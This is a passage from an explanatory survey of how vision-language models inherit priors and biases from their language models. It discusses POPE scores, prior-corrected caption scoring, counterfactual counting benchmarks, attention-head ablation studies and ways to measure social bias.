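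They also tracked synergy in LLaVA-1.5 during training. It stayed low while only the adapter was being trained on captions, and rose during visual instruction tuning, when the language model was trained too. This fits the earlier evidence that the caption stage mostly brings image vectors into a range the language model can use.

### Commercial models

Most of these experiments used open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. Outsiders can't compare those models with their own encoders or delete their visual tokens, because the weights are private. They can still change the image and check whether the answer changes. Tong and colleagues did this with GPT-4V and Gemini, but those models date from 2023.

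## Biases carried over from the language model

A language model learns from text that strawberries are red and dogs have four legs, and a vision-language model built on it starts with this knowledge. This knowledge helps when a photograph is blurred but misleads when the photograph shows something unusual. The Flamingo and BLIP-2 papers both warn that their models inherit the language model's faults, including ungrounded guesses, social biases and offensive language. The BLIP-2 paper also lists inaccurate and outdated knowledge as causes of bad answers. These warnings don't measure how much of a finished model's bias comes from its language model.

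### How a bias gets in

The language model's biases carry over most directly through its weights. A frozen language model keeps every association it learned from text, and one that is trained further probably keeps most of them. Biases can also come from instruction data written by a different language model. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training answers without access to the images, and sometimes filled in missing details with likely ones. A model trained on such answers can learn GPT-4's biases even if its own language model never had them.

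A biased answer doesn't show how the model acquired the bias, or whether it came from text. For example, a model could learn to expect dogs to have four legs from the image encoder or the caption training, since most dogs in photographs do. To test whether a bias came from the language model, researchers could put the same questions to the original text model and check whether its preferred answers predict the finished model's mistakes. They could also swap the language model while keeping the encoder, adapter and training data the same.

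### POPE: objects that would fit the scene

Half of POPE's yes/no questions are about objects that aren't in the photograph. These objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or, in the adversarial version, from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. For a photograph of a table with plates and glasses but no fork, an adversarial question might be whether there is a fork.

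The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model reports):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7. These are scores on the adversarial version from the LLaVA-1.5 paper:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
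| LLaVA, 7B | 70.1 |
| InstructBLIP, 14B | 72 |
| BLIP-2, 14B | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 84.2 |

The original LLaVA did little better than a model that ignores the image. LLaVA-1.5 gained 14 points, but it used higher-resolution images and far more short-answer training data in addition to a new adapter, so the table is poor evidence about the effect of adapters.

The difference between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP is more surprising because the language model is frozen in both, so changes to its weights can't explain why InstructBLIP scores nine points lower. InstructBLIP's instruction training may have made it more likely to answer yes. If so, training can make a model more biased without changing its language model.

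POPE can't show where a model learned to expect one object alongside another. Forks and plates appear together in text, in photographs, and in GPT-4's descriptions of COCO images, and POPE's photographs also come from COCO. Lan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 still reported 63% of objects after something else had replaced them, but this result doesn't show where the expectation came from either.

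### Dividing out the prior

If a model favours likely text, its own probabilities can be used to correct for this. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, did so for tasks in which a model has to choose the right caption for an image. The obvious method is to pick the caption t with the highest probability given the image i. By Bayes' rule, P(t | i) is proportional to P(i | t) · P(t), so a caption can win because it fits the image or because people often write it. Their corrected score is

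score = P(t | i) / P(t)^α

Setting α = 0 keeps the full prior, and setting α = 1 removes it. The formula follows from assuming that the images for a given caption have the same distribution in training and in the test, and that the test's captions follow a flattened version of the training distribution, proportional to P(t)^(1−α). To estimate P(t), Lin and colleagues give the model one to three random-noise images, so that only the text affects the probability.

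Suppose a photograph shows people posing in a kitchen. The two captions below come from the paper, but the probabilities are made up.

| Caption | P(t given i) | P(t) | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are posing in a kitchen | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.32 | 5.0 |
| People are cooking in a kitchen | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.27 | 2.5 |

Without a correction, "cooking" scores higher than "posing" because it is the more common activity in a kitchen. But the image makes "posing" five times as likely as it was without the image, and "cooking" only 2.5 times as likely, so "posing" scores higher when the correction strength α is above about 0.37.

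Lin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on Winoground and EqBen, which give credit only if the model picks the right caption for each of two images, so guessing would score 25. Setting α to 1 raised the Winoground score from 36.3 to 44.3 and the EqBen score from 25.7 to 42.9. The scores for choosing the right image for a given caption stayed the same, because P(t) is equal for both candidate images and cancels out.

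The correction can also do harm. In the ARO-Flickr benchmark, the wrong captions are scrambled versions of the right one, such as "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, picked the right caption out of five 99.1% of the time when given noise instead of an image. With the real image it scored 99.5%, but setting α = 1 lowered this to 44.5%. The model's preference for normal English is useful here because the wrong captions are gibberish. Developers therefore need some idea of the text a system will process before they choose α.

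P(t) measures the prior of the whole model, which may differ from that of a language model trained on text alone. On one part of SugarCrepe, where the wrong captions are plausible sentences and guessing gets 50%, BLIP scored 75.9% when given noise images, while the text model OPT scored 58.5% from the captions alone. BLIP isn't built on OPT, so the comparison is loose, but training on captions seems to add its own biases.

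### Counting legs and stripes

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on images that contradict common knowledge. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or an Adidas shoe a fourth stripe, and checked every image by hand. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

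All five models answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. This is their average accuracy on the test images:

| What the model has to judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one leg too many | 2.1% |
| Rows and columns of altered game boards | 2.3% |
| Elements of altered car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes of altered flags | 9.3% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
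| Chess pieces in an altered starting position | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered (yes/no) | 50.9% |

Average accuracy is 17.05% overall and 11.4% without the illusions, on which guessing would score 50%. Across all tasks, 75.7% of answers matched the expected wrong answer, such as four legs for the dog. Models that were simply bad at counting would have spread their errors over more numbers.

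Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vision encoders' output, and it got leg counts right 95.26% of the time. They conclude that the encoders capture the legs and that bias in the language model may interfere. This evidence is weaker than the score suggests, because the five models' weights are private, so the probed encoders presumably came from other models. The probe might also have detected traces of the image editing rather than the number of legs.

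Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", into the altered images lowered accuracy by another two to six points. The researchers take this as confirmation that the bias comes from text. The result shows that text can strengthen the bias, but most of the bias was there without the name.

The patterned grids are evidence that the bias is not purely inherited. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model's training data can have described them. The number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell, yet 43% of the answers about that cell matched the pattern. Some of the failure must therefore come from a tendency to extend whatever regularity the image contains.

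Removing the background more than doubled accuracy, to 38.1%, and cut the share of expected wrong answers to 35.1%. Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, helped very little. Longer reasoning helped up to a point, and accuracy on a subset of the questions peaked at about 40%. People working under a time limit scored between roughly 45% and 96%, and they counted an animal's legs almost perfectly after two seconds with an image.

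### Newer models

Later models still have the problem. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4 behave similarly. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of normal and altered images, including a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. *Seeing What Is Actually There* covers other kinds of questions, including some about fashion.

| Test | Who answered | Normal images | Altered images |
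|---|---|---|---|
| CounterCount | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Seeing What Is Actually There | GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 |
| Seeing What Is Actually There | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 |

Two open models, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 with 27 billion (62.1%), did better than Sonnet 5 on CounterCount's altered images. In both tests, most errors matched the usual answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that showing pairs of images together made the change easier for many models to notice but didn't reliably remove the bias.

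CounterCount's scores near 50% are hard to compare directly with Vo and colleagues' 17%, because CounterCount tested none of their five main models and its edits are often larger than a single extra leg. It also ran its models without reasoning, though turning reasoning on raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average in the four models where Alzahrani and colleagues tried it.

Models wrongly gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when the edit had removed a part, compared with 22–36% when it had added one. An extra leg is visible in the image, but a model can fill the gap left by a missing leg from memory.

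Replacing the subject's name in the question with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot", hardly changed the results, which shows that the picture is enough to trigger the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the bias originates on the vision side and not from language alone, but the experiment does not establish this. Once the visual tokens have identified a parrot, the language model can still supply the number of wings from what it learned in text.

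Models also attended less to the parts being counted when they got the count wrong. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, attention to those parts was 35% higher when the answer was correct. Increasing the attention raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings for each model. So lack of attention explains part of the failure, but probably not most of it.

### Attention heads that supply the prior

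An attention layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side, each with its own query, key and value matrices. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that determine whether a model answers from the image or from prior knowledge. They used 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked both what colour the object is in the picture and what colour it usually is. For the strawberry, the correct answer to the second question is red, which comes from prior knowledge.

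To find the important heads, they ran the model with both questions on the same image, then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. Let Δ be the model's raw score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The effect of the head is

R = (Δ after copying − Δ before) / (Δ in the run it came from − Δ before)

If Δ is 6 for the "usually" question and −4 for the "here" question, the two answers are 10 apart. When copying one head from "here" to "usually" lowers the 6 to 1, R = (1 − 6) / (−4 − 6) = 0.5, so that head alone moves the model halfway from red to blue. Only 2.5–4.8% of heads had a strong effect in either direction, and most of them were in the second half of the network.

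At the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, Lietzow and colleagues then zeroed the outputs of the heads that promoted the switch. The table gives the share of answers that changed from the right colour to the other one.

| Model | "Usually" question right before removal | "Usually" answers flipped | "Here" answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
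| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 2, 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2, 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models mostly answer with the colour in the picture, whichever question they are given. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models follow the image by default and rely on a small set of heads to override it with prior knowledge.

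The flip rates cover only images for which the model had answered both questions correctly, at most about 83 of the 469 for the smallest Qwen model. The researchers also found the heads by changing the question while keeping the image the same, which favours the result. When they instead found heads by changing the image, removing those heads flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of image-based answers, so these answers also depend on particular heads, though less heavily.

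Repeating the experiment on WHOOPS!, a set of images of odd scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, produced a similar but weaker pattern. Removing the heads flipped 38–59% of prior-based answers and 4–14% of image-based ones. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and the difference for LLaVA-NeXT could be due to chance.

In the colour test, models rely too much on the image and call strawberries blue even when asked what colour they usually are. In the counting tests, they rely too much on prior knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues describe the first kind of error as more common, but the counting results cast doubt on this. The type of property probably matters. An object's colour covers many patches and is easy to read from any of them, while counting legs requires finding each one and keeping track, so a model is more likely to fall back on a remembered answer. A useful follow-up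 would be to remove the same heads and then ask the model to count the legs of a five-legged dog, since the heads that supply prior knowledge when a question asks for it may not be the ones involved when that knowledge interferes with reading the image.

### Removing the heads that attend to the image

Shanbhag and colleagues did roughly the reverse with PaliGemma, ranking attention heads by how much they attend to visual tokens and suppressing the highest-ranked ones. They used another model, Gemma 3, to judge whether the resulting captions and answers were accurate.

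| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

They write that with 50 heads suppressed, captions relied heavily on generic priors and answers to questions were more often plausible but wrong, such as naming a common object instead of the one in the picture. The caption scores fit this description, but the answer scores don't, since accuracy was the same with 20 heads suppressed as with none. They give no accuracy figure for 50 heads and don't count how many errors matched a prior.

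The experiments used 100 to 200 samples, so an accuracy of 68% has a standard error of three to five points, and the rise to 72% is probably noise. The 17-point fall for captions is too large to dismiss as noise, but it could still come from general damage to the model. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen heads would help test this.

The two head-removal studies are compatible. Suppose the score for each answer is roughly a sum of contributions from heads that bring in the image and heads that bring in stored knowledge. If the knowledge heads are removed, the image determines the answer, as Lietzow and colleagues found, and if the image heads are removed, stored knowledge does, as Shanbhag and colleagues describe. "Default" in the first study then means only that the image usually determines the answer once the knowledge heads are gone, not that it could affect the answer without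 the image heads.

Neither study proves that the bias came from the language model. The heads are in layers taken from that model, but the developers trained those layers further on images, which may have changed what the heads do. Asking the original text model "What colour is a strawberry?" with and without the same heads would show whether they already supplied "red" before the image training.

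### Social bias

The same reasoning applies to stereotypes, where a mistake can harm someone. If a model calls a woman in a hospital coat a nurse and a man in the same coat a doctor, the difference might come from the language model, the image encoder or the training captions. It might also come from the photographs, if the men and women in them differ in their other clothing or their surroundings.

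Matched images help test whether a model describes people differently because of their appearance. Howard and others created SocialCounterfactuals (2024) for this purpose, with pictures that vary a person's apparent race or gender and keep the rest of the scene as similar as possible. If the model's descriptions differ consistently across these pictures, the person's appearance is the likely cause. Such a test can establish that the finished model is biased, but it can't separate the language model's contribution from the encoder's.

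The vision encoder is a plausible source of bias in LLaVA models. According to earlier studies cited in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025), CLIP models favour stereotypical associations, such as linking women with prompts about nursing. A CLIP model has its own text encoder and contains no part of Vicuna or Llama, so these associations come from its image-text training. A LLaVA model could therefore acquire a gender stereotype from CLIP even if its language model had none. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* mainly examines how irrelevant features of photographs can distort measurements of gender bias, which is another reason to prefer matched images.

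Researchers could test where a bias comes from by describing the same scenes to the text model in words, changing only "man" to "woman", and comparing how much its answers change with how much the full model's answers change on matched pictures. A similar pattern across many occupations would suggest that the full model inherited the bias from the language model. A stereotype that appears only with pictures would point to the encoder or the image training. The comparison would be imperfect because a sentence that mentions gender draws more attention to it than a photograph does.

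Until someone makes such a comparison for a given model, the social bias that BLIP-2 warns about is reasonable to expect but unmeasured. Alzahrani and colleagues write that language-model priors "transfer to multimodal reasoning" as stereotypes, but their experiments concern counting.

### Freezing, adapters and further training

With no image in the prompt, a frozen language model gives the same answers as it did before adapter training, biases included. With an image, the visual tokens act as extra context and can make a bias stronger or weaker, as InstructBLIP's low POPE score suggests. None of the experiments described here uses altered images or stereotypes to compare the same system trained with a frozen language model and with a trainable one, so they can't show whether freezing makes bias worse.

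The three model families in Lietzow and colleagues' study use an MLP, merged patches and a linear projection, and all show the same imbalance between the two kinds of answer, so it doesn't depend on any one of these designs. The study included no resampler and no model with Flamingo's cross-attention. If a Q-Former drops the colour of a button, the language model can only guess it from its priors, so strong compression could plausibly increase reliance on them. To test this, researchers would have to change only the adapter and count how many errors match the usual answer.

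Results are mixed on whether larger models are more biased. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral were about 1.26 times as biased as smaller ones. In CounterCount, larger models did better within each open family except Gemma 3. A larger language model has learned more facts that can mislead it, but it may also be better at using the image, and which effect is stronger seems to vary.

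Training on a relevant task helps. Molmo and Moondream, whose developers trained them to count, averaged 36% on Vo and colleagues' images, about twice the score of the five commercial models. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes a more controlled test with two Qwen2.5-VL models. Both started at 0% on the altered animals, although they counted almost perfectly on a version of the task without the bias. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals with varying numbers of legs, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 23.1% with reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model reached about 22% with either method.

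The gains on other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. The models had apparently learned to check the picture for an animal's legs, but not whenever a question had a usual answer.
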